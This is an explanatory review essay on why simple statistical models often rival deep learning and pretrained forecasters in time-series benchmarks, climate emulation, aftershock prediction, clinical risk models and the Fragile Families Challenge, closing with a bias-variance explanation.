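- **Naive forecast:** repeat the last value (persistence), so ŷ(T+h) = y(T).
- **Seasonal naive forecast:** repeat the value from the same point in the last season, so ŷ(T+h) = y(T+h−m). Here m is the length of the season, such as 12 for monthly data. Forecasts more than one season ahead repeat the same season again.
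- **Exponential smoothing:** keep a running level, ℓ(t) = α·y(t) + (1−α)·ℓ(t−1), and forecast ŷ(T+h) = ℓ(T).

If α is 0.5, the latest value gets half of the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. If α is 1, exponential smoothing is the same as the naive forecast. Fuller versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern, and software can choose a version automatically. The main classical alternative is ARIMA, which predicts from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors, often after replacing the values with the changes between them.

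The usual metric is the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

MASE = (average absolute error of the forecasts) / (average absolute change over m steps in the history)

For example, if the past values are 10, 12, 11, 13 and 14, with no season, then m is 1. The absolute changes are 2, 1, 2 and 1, so the denominator is their average, 1.5. If the next two values are 15 and 17, a method that predicts 15 and 16 has an average error of 0.5 and a MASE of 0.33. The naive forecast predicts 14 twice, so its average error is 2 and its MASE is 1.33. A method can therefore have a MASE above 1 and still beat the naive forecast, because the denominator uses one-step changes while the forecast may cover many steps. Many benchmarks solve this by dividing a model's MASE by that of the seasonal naive forecast on the same task.

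MASE can also be misleading when most values are zero, because the median is then zero and forecasting the median minimizes absolute error. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati found in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) that a version of Chronos, Amazon's pretrained forecaster, had a MASE of 0.6398 on US rain gauges. About 73% of the days were dry, and forecasting no rain every day gave the same score.

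### Two competitions

The M competitions, named after the forecaster Spyros Makridakis, have compared forecasting methods since 1982. Simple methods did well from the start. Theta, which won the third competition, combined a straight line with exponential smoothing.

In the fourth competition, M4, entries that relied only on machine learning did badly. Smyl won by combining a standard exponential smoothing model with a recurrent network, which processes a series step by step and retains information from earlier steps. He describes the method in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (2020).

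The hybrid had a modest advantage over simple methods. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, rescored the published forecasts on 1,000 of M4's monthly series. Their main measure averages MASE and a percentage error, both relative to a naive forecast with seasonal adjustment. Smyl's hybrid scored 0.848 and the plain average of three kinds of exponential smoothing scored 0.911, so the hybrid's error was 7% lower. A weighted combination of forecasting methods, which came second in the original contest, did slightly better than the hybrid on this sample, scoring 0.831.

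M5 was a clearer win for machine learning, though not for deep learning. Entrants had to predict 42,840 series of Walmart sales (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022, *M5 accuracy competition*). An undergraduate won with gradient-boosted trees, a method that grows small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. But exponential smoothing, a simple method, outperformed 92.5% of submissions, according to the textbook chapter *Exponential smoothing*.

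### One linear layer against five transformers

By 2022, many researchers were using transformers, the networks behind modern language models, to forecast hundreds of steps ahead. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared five of them with a model that has a single layer:

ŷ(T+h) = Σ w(h,i) · y(T−i), summed over the last L values

The model has a separate set of weights for each future step. If the last three values are 10, 12 and 14, the weights 0, −1 and 2 give 16 for the next step, and the weights 0, −2 and 3 give 18 for the one after, so the model can continue a trend. It becomes the naive forecast if the last value has a weight of 1 and all others have 0, or the seasonal naive forecast if the weight of 1 is instead on the value one season before the step being forecast. Training finds the weights that best fit the training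 data. The model uses the same weights for every series in a dataset and ignores any relation between the series.

Zeng and colleagues also tried two variants. DLinear splits the input into a smooth trend and a remainder and fits a linear layer to each. NLinear subtracts the last value from the input and adds it back to the forecast, which helps when the level of a series drifts.

They tested the models on nine datasets. This table gives the mean squared error on six of them:

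| Dataset | Steps ahead | Best linear model | Best transformer | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 96 hours | 0.140 | 0.193 | 1.588 |
| Road traffic | 96 hours | 0.410 | 0.587 | 2.723 |
| Weather station | 96 ten-minute steps | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| Exchange rates | 96 days | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.081 |
| Influenza-like illness | 36 weeks | 1.703 | 2.679 | 7.130 |
| Power equipment (ETTh1) | 96 hours | 0.374 | 0.376 | 1.295 |

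The best transformer here was FEDformer, which has about 20.7 million parameters, compared with 140,000 for DLinear. On exchange rates, even the naive forecast's error was 45% lower than FEDformer's.

Zeng and colleagues suspected that earlier papers had missed this because their baselines were weak. The methods that transformers beat in those papers predicted one step at a time and fed each prediction back in as input, so their errors built up. The transformers and the linear model predict all the steps at once.

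The comparison somewhat favored the linear models, however. The table shows the best of three linear models, which were given the last 336 values, while the transformers were given only 96. The researchers justified this by showing that a longer input did not help the transformers. But when the plain linear model was also given only 96 values, its error on ETTh1 was higher than FEDformer's at all four forecast lengths, for example 0.400 against 0.376 at the shortest. On exchange rates its error was still much lower, at 0.084 against 0.148. Some of the linear models' advantage therefore came from making better use of a long history.

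In another test, the researchers randomly shuffled the input values. On exchange rates, this raised the linear model's error by 27% on average but changed the errors of FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer by only about 0.1%. The most useful input for forecasting an exchange rate is its latest value, and a model that does equally well on shuffled data can't be using it. On ETTh1, which has clearer cycles, shuffling raised the error of the linear model by 81%, FEDformer by 73% and Autoformer by 57%, but Informer by only 2%. So two of the three transformers could use the order of the values when the data had a clear pattern.

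### Replies to the linear model

*Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) suggests why the linear model did so well. A linear layer easily learns a repeating cycle, since it only has to put weight on the values one cycle earlier. It works less well when a series has no regular cycle, or when the series in a dataset have cycles of different lengths.

The result depends a lot on the datasets. Electricity use and traffic follow strong daily and weekly cycles, and exchange rates are so hard to predict that repeating the last value is close to the best anyone can do. A complex model has little to add in either case. Zeng and colleagues limited their conclusion to the existing benchmarks and said a single linear layer would have trouble with sudden changes in a series.

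The best-known reply was PatchTST, a 2023 transformer that was more accurate than the linear models on most of the same datasets. It cuts a series into short stretches called patches and treats each patch as one unit of input. This addressed one of the main criticisms, that a single number in a series, unlike a word in a sentence, carries little meaning. Most leading pretrained forecasters now use patches.

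Other researchers used language models trained on text to forecast time series. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) tested three such methods by removing the language model or replacing it with either a single attention layer (the part of a transformer that relates the inputs to one another) or one small transformer block. The replacements started from random weights, with no pretraining on text. The forecasts were no worse without the language model.

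The review *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence on language models in forecasting mixed. It warns that if an experiment changes other parts when it removes the language model, it compares two different systems. The 2024 study largely avoids this problem because it kept the rest of each method the same. Its result covers only what pretraining on text adds and doesn't apply to networks pretrained on time series.

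### Pretrained forecasters in 2026

Chronos-2 from Amazon and TimesFM-3 from Google are transformers that forecast a series they have never trained on, using only its history and any related data the user supplies. They have 120 million and 330 million parameters, which is small compared with language models. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) reports that Google's model trained on more than a trillion data points and ranks first among pretrained models on three public benchmarks.

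*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful comparison with older methods. The table shows how much lower each method's MASE was than the seasonal naive forecast's, averaged over many tasks. The statistical ensemble combines automatic versions of ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta.

| Method | fev-bench (100 tasks) | Chronos-Bench-II (27 tasks) | GIFT-Eval (97 tasks) |
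|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 35.5% | 26.5% | 30.2% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 30.3% | 23.3% | 29.5% |
| PatchTST, trained on each task | 18.4% | 17.7% | 15.1% |
| Statistical ensemble | 15.7% | 19.6% | −52.6% |
| Automatic ARIMA | 11.2% | 16.0% | −7.4% |

The size of the lead depends on the benchmark. GIFT-Eval has many series with measurements every few minutes or seconds, and the statistical methods did worse there than the seasonal naive forecast, so beating them is not much of an achievement. Chronos-Bench-II mostly has short histories, which suit these methods better, and Chronos-2's error there was about 9% lower than the ensemble's.

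On fev-bench, Chronos-2's error was about 23% lower than the ensemble's. Part of this gap came from Chronos-2's use of related series and outside information such as planned promotions, but without them it would still have beaten the seasonal naive forecast by about 31%. The ensemble beat that forecast by 15.7%. It failed to finish 11 of the 100 tasks, and the benchmark gave it the seasonal naive score on those. Leaving them out would raise its improvement to only about 17.5%, so the failures explain little of the gap.

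Architecture probably matters less than training. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) reports that an ordinary transformer's accuracy on GIFT-Eval was statistically indistinguishable from that of Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5.

Ebrahim and colleagues, statisticians at Alexandria University, are less positive. They generated 7,200 artificial series from nine known processes and forecast each one 12 steps ahead. For each combination of process and history length, TimesFM-3's average error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method. The worst ratio was 2.22 for automatic ARIMA and higher for every other classical method.

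Classical methods failed worst with only two years of monthly data. In one case, the data came from an exponential smoothing model, but automatic exponential smoothing scored a MASE of 3.03, against 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. The software left out the seasonal pattern because two cycles were too few to fit one. With at least four years of data from a seasonal ARIMA process, automatic ARIMA's error was 21–24% lower than TimesFM-3's. This suggests that pretraining helps most when a series is too short to show its pattern.

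On the M4 monthly series, TimesFM-3 scored 0.862, slightly behind Smyl's 2018 hybrid and almost level with a plain average of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, which scored 0.868. These series had long histories, with a median of 281 months.

Pretrained models can also make strange mistakes. When Ebrahim and colleagues extended the forecasts to 48 steps, one process had already levelled off near 200. TimesFM-3 predicted that it would fall to 128. Its MASE was 8.37, compared with 1.11 for repeating the last value. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) reports that Chronos-2 and two other pretrained models had trouble continuing simple exponential growth.

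### Had the models already seen the test data?

Developers collect training data from the same public archives that supply the benchmarks, so a model may be tested on series it was trained on. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a count of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained forecasters. Only about 6% of those datasets had never appeared in any model's training data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark that accidentally included three datasets used to pretrain several of the models it tested. Those models had much lower errors on the three datasets.

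Leakage is hard to rule out. *TSFMAudit* (2026) explains that the same series can reappear under another name, in other units or cut at different points. Leakage can also be indirect, since two nearby weather stations record the same storms. *Chronos-2* (2025), the first report on Amazon's model, says the model's training data overlapped with the training portions of some GIFT-Eval datasets, but not with the test portions.

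Yang and colleagues measured how much leakage might help. They compared 299 stretches of rainfall data from the training files of the original Chronos models with 300 stretches from nearby gauges that were not in those files. The models predicted the stretches from the training files slightly less accurately. After adjusting for difficulty, the researchers estimated that any advantage from leakage was at most 5–6% of the models' training loss.

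They then added copies of some series to the training data of several models. Most models had to be trained on a copy between 8 and 80 times before they predicted that series noticeably better, whereas Chronos's original training included each day of rainfall only about once. However, rainfall is very noisy, and other data may be easier to memorise. Yang and colleagues also mention earlier work in which Moirai, another pretrained model, usually did better on affected datasets when its training had included related data.

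An experiment by Ansari and colleagues gives the best evidence that leakage doesn't explain the lead. They trained a version of Chronos-2 only on artificial series, so it could not have seen any test data. It still beat the seasonal naive forecast by 32.9% on fev-bench. The same model trained on real and artificial data beat that forecast by 35.2%, and the statistical ensemble beat it by 15.7%. Some of the artificial series came from exponential smoothing and from models closely related to ARIMA, so the network may have learned partly to recognise which classical pattern a series follows. The automatic statistical methods have to work that out from the series alone.

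Newer benchmarks also use fresh data. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *It's TIME*, built 98 tasks from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. According to *Toto 2.0* (2026), they deliberately left out ETTh1, electricity, traffic and weather, four of the datasets on which the linear model first became known. TimesFM-3's MASE was 36% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's on these tasks and 33% lower on GIFT-Eval, according to results in *t0* (2026). So its lead over the simplest baseline holds on fresh data. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a continually updated benchmark, also found that pretrained models consistently beat statistical ones on its ten datasets.

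Ebrahim and colleagues found no such lead on 101 economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends. Automatic ARIMA had an average MASE of 0.540 and TimesFM-3 had 0.607, a difference that could be due to chance. A few large errors raised TimesFM-3's average. For example, it predicted that the interest rate cuts of 2024 would go much further than they did.

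### Forecasting epidemics

US forecast hubs collect influenza and COVID-19 predictions from many teams and score every model against a persistence baseline, whose central forecast is the latest reported value. This baseline is hard to beat a week ahead because case numbers usually change slowly, but it is much weaker over several months. In the influenza data that Zeng and colleagues used, repeating the last value for 36 weeks gave an error about four times that of the linear model, partly because influenza is seasonal.

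The hubs ask for ranges as well as single numbers, and score the ranges with the weighted interval score. For a 90% range, the score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Suppose 130 people go to hospital. A forecast of 80 to 120 scores 40 + 20 × 10 = 240, while a wider forecast of 60 to 140 scores 80, which is better. A team therefore does best by making its ranges as narrow as its knowledge allows. The full score is a weighted combination of the scores for several such ranges.

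Europe has a similar hub, RespiCast, which also provides a simple baseline. Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on the hub's data for respiratory infections in 31 countries, over 67 rounds of forecasts between October 2024 and January 2026. Using only past infection rates, Chronos-2 was about as accurate one week ahead as the hub's ensemble, which combines the forecasts of many specialist teams. At longer ranges it was significantly better, and predicting all the countries together improved its accuracy further.

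That is a strong result for a general-purpose model, because the ensemble is much harder to beat than persistence. But the specialist teams made their forecasts in real time, while Amazon's researchers produced at least the earlier rounds of Chronos-2 forecasts afterwards. Health agencies often revise their first counts, so Chronos-2 would have had an advantage if its input included the corrected figures. Submitting its forecasts to a hub every week, alongside the other teams, would remove that doubt.

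## Does the pattern hold for climate, earthquakes, patients and life outcomes?

The pattern mostly holds in all four fields. Linear models match or come close to much more complex ones at predicting local climate change, aftershock locations, patient outcomes and families' life outcomes. Complex models do slightly better on rainfall when the training data contain little noise, and on surgical risk when trained on millions of operations.

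### Climate: local change as a multiple of global warming

Earth system models simulate the atmosphere, oceans and land over centuries, and they are very expensive to run. Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, estimate that five 250-year runs of one such model would cost about $325,000 in cloud computing. Researchers therefore train emulators, which are fast models that approximate the results for emission pathways nobody has simulated. (This is a different task from forecasting next week's weather, where deep models do very well.)

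The usual simple emulator is linear pattern scaling, which treats local change as a fixed multiple of global warming. In the version that Lütjens and colleagues used, it has two steps:

global warming = a × (total CO₂ emitted so far) + b

local change = c × (global warming) + d

The values of a and b are the same everywhere, but each grid cell on the map has its own c and d. If a cell has c = 2 and d = 0, then 1.5 °C of global warming means 3 °C of local warming. The same method can predict rainfall, with c as the change in local rainfall per degree of global warming. The method assumes that a given amount of global warming always has the same local effect, whatever caused the warming.

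ClimateBench, a popular benchmark for emulators, provides six simulated scenarios for training and asks for the climate of 2080–2100 in another. The correct answers are averages over three runs of the same climate model. An earlier test of pattern scaling on ClimateBench had used the true global temperatures as input, which gave it an unfair advantage, and later papers named deep models as the most accurate. Lütjens and colleagues removed the advantage by making pattern scaling estimate the global temperature from emissions. This table gives the errors on the local 21-year averages, where lower is better:

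| Variable | Linear pattern scaling | ClimaX (foundation model) | CNN-LSTM (smaller neural network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.079 | 0.085 | 0.107 |
| Difference between day and night temperature | 8.02 | 6.69 | 9.92 |
| Rainfall | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.13 |
| Heavy rainfall | 2.25 | 2.68 | 2.61 |

Pattern scaling, with about 28,000 parameters, and ClimaX, with 108 million, each did better on six of the benchmark's twelve scores. ClimaX was better at predicting global average rainfall and the temperature difference between day and night. That difference depends heavily on aerosols, tiny particles in the air that pattern scaling leaves out.

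The temperature result is unsurprising, because warming is roughly proportional to total CO₂ emissions. But rainfall responds to warming in more complicated ways, so a neural network should have had an advantage there. Lütjens and colleagues suspected that it didn't because of natural variability. Two runs of a climate model with the same emissions but slightly different starting conditions have their wet and dry decades at different times. No emulator can predict these fluctuations from emissions, but a flexible one can fit them in its training data. Averaging n independent runs divides the size of the fluctuations by √n, so averaging three runs reduces them to 58% of their original size and averaging fifty reduces them to 14%.

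To test this, they used a different climate model with fifty runs per scenario. They trained pattern scaling and a CNN-LSTM on averages of one to fifty runs, and always scored them against the average of all fifty. Pattern scaling predicted local rainfall better with three runs, the two methods were equally accurate at about six, and the network was better with more. With all fifty, the network's error was 0.0748 mm per day, 5% lower than pattern scaling's 0.0785. Pattern scaling predicted local temperature better for every number of runs, and with all fifty its error was 27% lower than the network's.

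The scoring always used the fifty-run average, so noise in the test answers does not explain pattern scaling's win with three runs. Most climate models have only one to ten runs per scenario, so for many users pattern scaling is as good as the network or better. The ranking also depends on which runs are used. With some sets of three, the network predicted rainfall better, so it might have beaten pattern scaling on ClimateBench if the benchmark had used a different three.

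The researchers stopped training the network when its error on the test data stopped improving, a mild form of leakage that favours the network. But they did not tune its other settings, which may have put it at a disadvantage. They also did not repeat the experiment with ClimaX. They expect deep emulators to be more useful where pattern scaling has known problems, such as daily extremes or scenarios in which temperatures rise and then fall.

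### Earthquakes: 13,451 parameters against two

The climate network had a complicated relationship to learn, but a dispute about aftershocks shows what can happen when the relationship is simple.

In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) tried to predict where aftershocks occur in the year after a large earthquake. They divided the ground around each earthquake into cubes 5 km wide and labelled each cube by whether it contained any aftershocks. For each cube, they calculated how the earthquake had changed the stress in the rock. Their neural network's twelve inputs were the absolute values of the six independent components of this stress change and the negatives of those values. The network had six layers of 50 units and 13,451 parameters.

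They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random cube with aftershocks than to a random cube without them. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.849 on earthquakes kept out of training, while Coulomb failure stress change, perhaps the most widely used measure in the field, scored 0.583. But only 6% of the cubes the network flagged contained aftershocks, compared with 3% for the Coulomb measure.

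Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, got an AUC of 0.85 on the same data with a logistic regression that has one input and two parameters:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ x)))

Here x is the sum of the absolute values of the six stress components. Then they dropped stress altogether and used r, the distance to the fault rupture, and d, the average distance that the two sides of the fault slipped, both in metres. This version has three parameters and scored 0.86:

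probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d)))

After an earthquake with an average slip of 1 metre, the formula gives 0.71 for a cube 10 km from the rupture and 0.33 for one 50 km away. These scores are useful for ranking cubes but are far too high to be read as probabilities, because the training data had equal numbers of cubes with and without aftershocks. In the test, only 5.4% of the cubes that scored above 0.5 contained aftershocks.

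Brendan Meade, one of the network's developers, replied in *Nature* that a simpler model's ability to approximate the network was "a core result of our paper", according to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019). He has a point, since DeVries and colleagues reported that each of three simple stress measures explained more than 98% of the variation in the network's predictions for an idealised fault. One of their figures also gives AUCs of about 0.847 for two of these measures used alone.

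But their abstract compares the network's accuracy only with the Coulomb measure. Nearly all of the improvement from 0.583 to 0.849 came from using a better measure of stress, though a reader of the abstract would naturally credit deep learning. The network could still have been valuable if it had led the researchers to that measure. Mignan and Broccardo say it didn't, because Meade, DeVries and others had already reached about 0.85 with the same simple measures in 2017. DeVries and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously proposed one of the three measures, the sum of absolute values, as an explanation for aftershock locations.

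Synced also reports that Rajiv Shah, a data scientist, argued that leakage had inflated the network's score. His evidence was that the network did better on the test data than on the training data. DeVries and Meade rejected this and said their aim was to gain insight into aftershocks. Leakage probably wasn't the main reason for the high score, since a two-parameter regression did equally well and can memorise almost nothing.

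*Forecasting aftershocks* (Mignan, 2019) argues that the task never suited deep learning. The network received each cube separately, as a row of twelve numbers, rather than a map of the area, so it could not use patterns across neighbouring cubes. Seismologists also already knew that aftershocks become rarer with distance from the rupture, which is most of what the three-parameter formula contains. *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (Mignan and Broccardo, 2019) reviews 77 papers and concludes that simpler models seemed to do as well or better.

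Deep models have since had some success on a related task. Human Progress' *AI predicts how many earthquake aftershocks will strike*, which quotes a *Nature* news report, describes three papers in which deep models beat a leading conventional model for forecasting earthquakes. According to the *Nature* report, the findings are preliminary and apply only to limited situations, such as the period after a large earthquake.

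### Patients: the advantage depends on the quality of the comparison

Doctors use prediction models to estimate risks such as a patient's chance of dying after an operation. The traditional method is logistic regression on a table of facts about each patient, such as age and test results. Many researchers have tried to improve on it with machine learning, which here means methods that find curves and interactions automatically, such as random forests and neural networks.

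Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, collected 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that had tried both approaches. They compared AUCs for 282 pairs of models and checked each pair for five possible sources of bias:

- The researchers tested the models in a biased or unclear way, for example by choosing settings with the test data.
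- They selected input variables from the data for only one of the two methods.
- They treated continuous variables differently, for example by cutting age into groups for the regression only.
- They considered different inputs for the two methods.
- They corrected for rare outcomes in only one of the two.

A comparison counted as low risk only if it was clearly free of all five. Christodoulou and colleagues averaged the results using the logit of the AUC, ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), which has no upper or lower limit. In the 145 low-risk comparisons, the average difference in logit AUC between machine learning and regression was 0.00. In the other 137, machine learning averaged 0.34 higher. If the regression has an AUC of 0.75, that difference gives machine learning an AUC of about 0.81, a considerable improvement.

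This suggests that much of the reported advantage came from unfair comparisons, though the two groups of studies may have differed in other ways, such as the diseases they covered. The average of zero has a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18, so when a regression has an AUC of 0.75, the average machine learning model could plausibly have an AUC anywhere from 0.71 to 0.78.

The review also contains little evidence about deep learning. Only 26 of the studies used neural networks, and 22 of those networks had a single hidden layer. The median study had 1,250 patients, which is very few for a complex model. The review excluded predictions from images and other data with very many variables, where neural networks would probably do best.

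Newer studies have far more patients. *Simple models match complex AI in surgery risk* (Yesil, 2026) describes a test of models that predict complications and other outcomes in the 30 days after surgery. The researchers trained the models on about 5 million operations from 2018 to 2022 and tested them on 963,565 operations from 2024. Every model used the same 69 variables. A transformer designed for tables had the highest AUC on all four outcomes, between 0.755 and 0.955. Logistic regression scored only 0.010 to 0.030 lower.

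Yesil's conclusion that hospitals have no reason to use the more complex model goes a little too far, for the reason Friedman gave in his reply to Hand. At an AUC of 0.955, the transformer ranks 4.5% of pairs of patients in the wrong order. If the regression's AUC were 0.010 lower on that outcome, it would rank 5.5% wrong, over a fifth more mistakes. Whether this matters depends on how doctors use the ranking.

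Studies of heart surgery show a similarly small lead. The review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026) reports that models trained on 227,087 UK patients predicted deaths in hospital with an AUC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, the established risk score.

The evidence on organ transplants conflicts. *Immunosuppressive regimens and long-term kidney transplant outcomes* (Apanisile, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Cox regression, the standard linear method for predicting the time until an event, with four machine learning methods, using the same inputs for 228,855 kidney recipients. Cox regression was about as accurate as the others. Its C-index, a version of the AUC for survival times, was 0.685 for transplant failure and 0.704 for death. But the machine learning methods mostly ran with default settings, and one of the four was itself a penalised Cox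 regression.

*XGBoost Outperforms Traditional Transplant Regulatory Models Based on Regression* (2026) reports the opposite. XGBoost, a form of gradient-boosted trees, predicted whether kidney recipients would survive the first year with an AUC of 0.763. The regression-based model that US regulators use scored 0.656. XGBoost also did better for hearts, livers and lungs. Gaps this large are a good reason to reconsider the official models. But to show that the decision trees were responsible for the improvement, researchers would need to fit a new regression to the same data and inputs, as Apanisile and colleagues did.

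Machine learning is also hard to compare with conventional models in reviews of specific diseases. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* (2026), a review on tears in the body's main artery, gives machine learning models a pooled score of 0.891 for predicting early deaths, while conventional risk scores typically reach 0.70–0.82. But these figures come from different groups of patients, and the machine learning studies had a high risk of bias, according to the review. *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* (2025) found that machine learning predicted better for every type of cancer except cervical cancer, but the studies did not consistently include a conventional model for comparison.

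For stroke, *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) reports an average AUC of 0.83 for regression (range 0.78 to 0.87) and 0.81 for machine learning (range 0.65 to 0.98). According to the review, the weaker results are partly due to small samples. Small samples can also produce scores that are too high by chance, so the 0.98 needs checking too.

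Hu (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, argues that neither approach is best everywhere and that hospitals would gain more from better data than from more complex models. Clinical tables often have few patients, noisy measurements and a small number of variables that doctors chose because they already knew they were important. Hu cites a study in which random forests could need over 20 times as many events (such as deaths) per variable as logistic regression.

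AUC also doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are accurate. If a model doubles every patient's estimated risk, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a patient with a 10% risk of dying will hear that it is 20%. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match real frequencies, and 79% of the studies that Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed did not address it. Two models with equal AUCs may therefore differ in usefulness, and calibration could favour either one.

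### Life outcomes: 160 teams and a small regression

Medical researchers usually test their own models. In social science, the best evidence comes from an open competition, the Fragile Families Challenge. *Introduction to the Special Collection on the Fragile Families Challenge*, by Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, describes it as a mass collaboration to measure how predictable people's lives are.

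The data came from a long-running study that followed American families from their children's birth. Contestants received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, according to VentureBeat's *AI is bad at predicting GPA, grit, eviction, job training, layoffs*. They had to predict six outcomes, including the child's school grades and whether the family would be evicted. They could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored their predictions against hidden outcomes.

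The 160 teams submitted more than 3,000 models, many of which used complex methods and thousands of variables. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), the main report on the results, says that even the best predictions were not very accurate and were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark, a regression with four inputs. Within each outcome, the size of the error depended strongly on the family being predicted and only weakly on the method.

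Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told VentureBeat that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing some important variable. Luck can limit the accuracy of even a model that knows every family's risk exactly. Suppose half of all families have a 5% risk of eviction and the other half have a 15% risk. Predicting the average of 10% for everyone gives a mean squared error of 0.0900, while predicting each family's true risk gives 0.0875. No model could do better, yet the error falls by less than 3%, even though the model correctly identifies the families with three times the risk of the others.

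A missing variable would produce much the same results. If a family did badly because of an illness or a quarrel that nobody recorded, models of every kind would make a similar mistake about that family. This fits the finding that errors depended mostly on the family.

A third possibility is that the variables contained more information than the teams could extract. The teams had about 2,100 families with known outcomes and six times as many variables, so a complex model could easily fit chance patterns. Since all the teams worked with the same families, the competition can't separate this explanation from the other two. Data on many more families would help separate them, because more data would make complicated patterns easier to learn but would not remove luck or supply a missing variable. The organisers concluded only that the results suggest practical limits to predicting life outcomes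 "in some settings".

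## Why do simple models do so well on these tasks?

Simple models do well mainly because these tasks offer few independent cases and noisy measurements, and the effects being predicted are mostly additive. A complex model can represent more patterns, but it needs enough clean data to tell real patterns from chance ones. Many large models also learned things in pretraining that have little to do with their later task. Metrics that favour predicting averages and unfair comparisons explain some of the results, but simple models have also done well in contests with hidden data.

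### Bias and variance

Suppose researchers could repeat a study many times, each time collecting new training data and fitting the same kind of model. For any particular case, the average of all the predictions might be wrong, and the individual predictions would also scatter around that average. The expected squared error therefore has three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

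Noise is the variation in the outcome that the inputs cannot explain. Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the true expected outcome. Variance is how much the predictions scatter from one training set to another. A model that can't represent an interaction has a bias that no amount of data will remove. A flexible model has less bias, but its predictions depend more on which cases are in the training data.

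In an ordinary regression, every fitted weight picks up some noise. With noise variance σ², p parameters and n cases, the variance of the predictions is about σ²p/n. Take a noise variance of 1 and compare two models. A linear model with 10 parameters misses an interaction, which adds 0.05 to its squared error. A flexible model with 100 parameters misses nothing. Leaving out the noise, which affects both equally, their errors are:

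linear model: 0.05 + 10/n

flexible model: 100/n

| Training cases | Linear model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 1,800 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 20,000 | 0.051 | 0.005 |

At 200 cases, the flexible model's error is five times the simple model's, even though only the flexible model can represent the true relationship. The two models tie at 1,800 cases. If the noise variance were 2, they would tie at 3,600. If instead the interaction were worth only 0.01, they would tie at 9,000. Even at 20,000 cases, the flexible model's advantage would look small, because the total errors, including noise, are 1.005 for the flexible model and 1.051 for the simple one.

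The formula also underestimates the flexible model's error when there are few cases. For new cases with normally distributed inputs, the exact variance is σ²p/(n − p − 1), so the flexible model's error at 200 cases is 1.01 instead of 0.50.

If fitting weights is so costly, it can be better not to fit them at all. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, made this argument decades before deep learning. His method puts all the inputs on the same scale, gives each one a plus or minus sign according to what experts expect, and adds them up with equal weights. He compared its correlation with the outcome to that of a regression tested on new cases:

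| Outcome | People | Inputs | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon students' later ratings by faculty | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression beat equal weights only on the psychiatric data, which had 78 patients for each input. Dawes reports that regression needs as many as 15 or 20 cases per input before its weights beat equal ones. Equal weights don't have to be estimated from data, and the additive baseline for pairs of genes has the same advantage. Wrong weights also do little harm. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. But somebody still has to choose the right inputs and know the direction of each effect.

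### Why counting parameters misleads

For a network with 10 million parameters and 1,000 training cases, the formula σ²p/n gives an absurd variance, 10,000 times that of the noise. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) points out that networks with far more parameters than cases often predict well. As a network grows, its error on new cases can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. The second fall typically starts once the network is large enough to fit every training case exactly. Many different settings of the weights then fit the data equally well, and training tends to find a fairly smooth one.

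A better measure is the effective number of parameters, which is roughly how many the data really determine. Ridge regression shows how this works. If the inputs are uncorrelated, each weight counts as only a fraction of a parameter:

Σx² / (Σx² + λ)

With no penalty, 100 weights count as 100 parameters, but they count as only 10 if the penalty λ is nine times Σx² for every input. The penalty lowers the variance but adds some bias.

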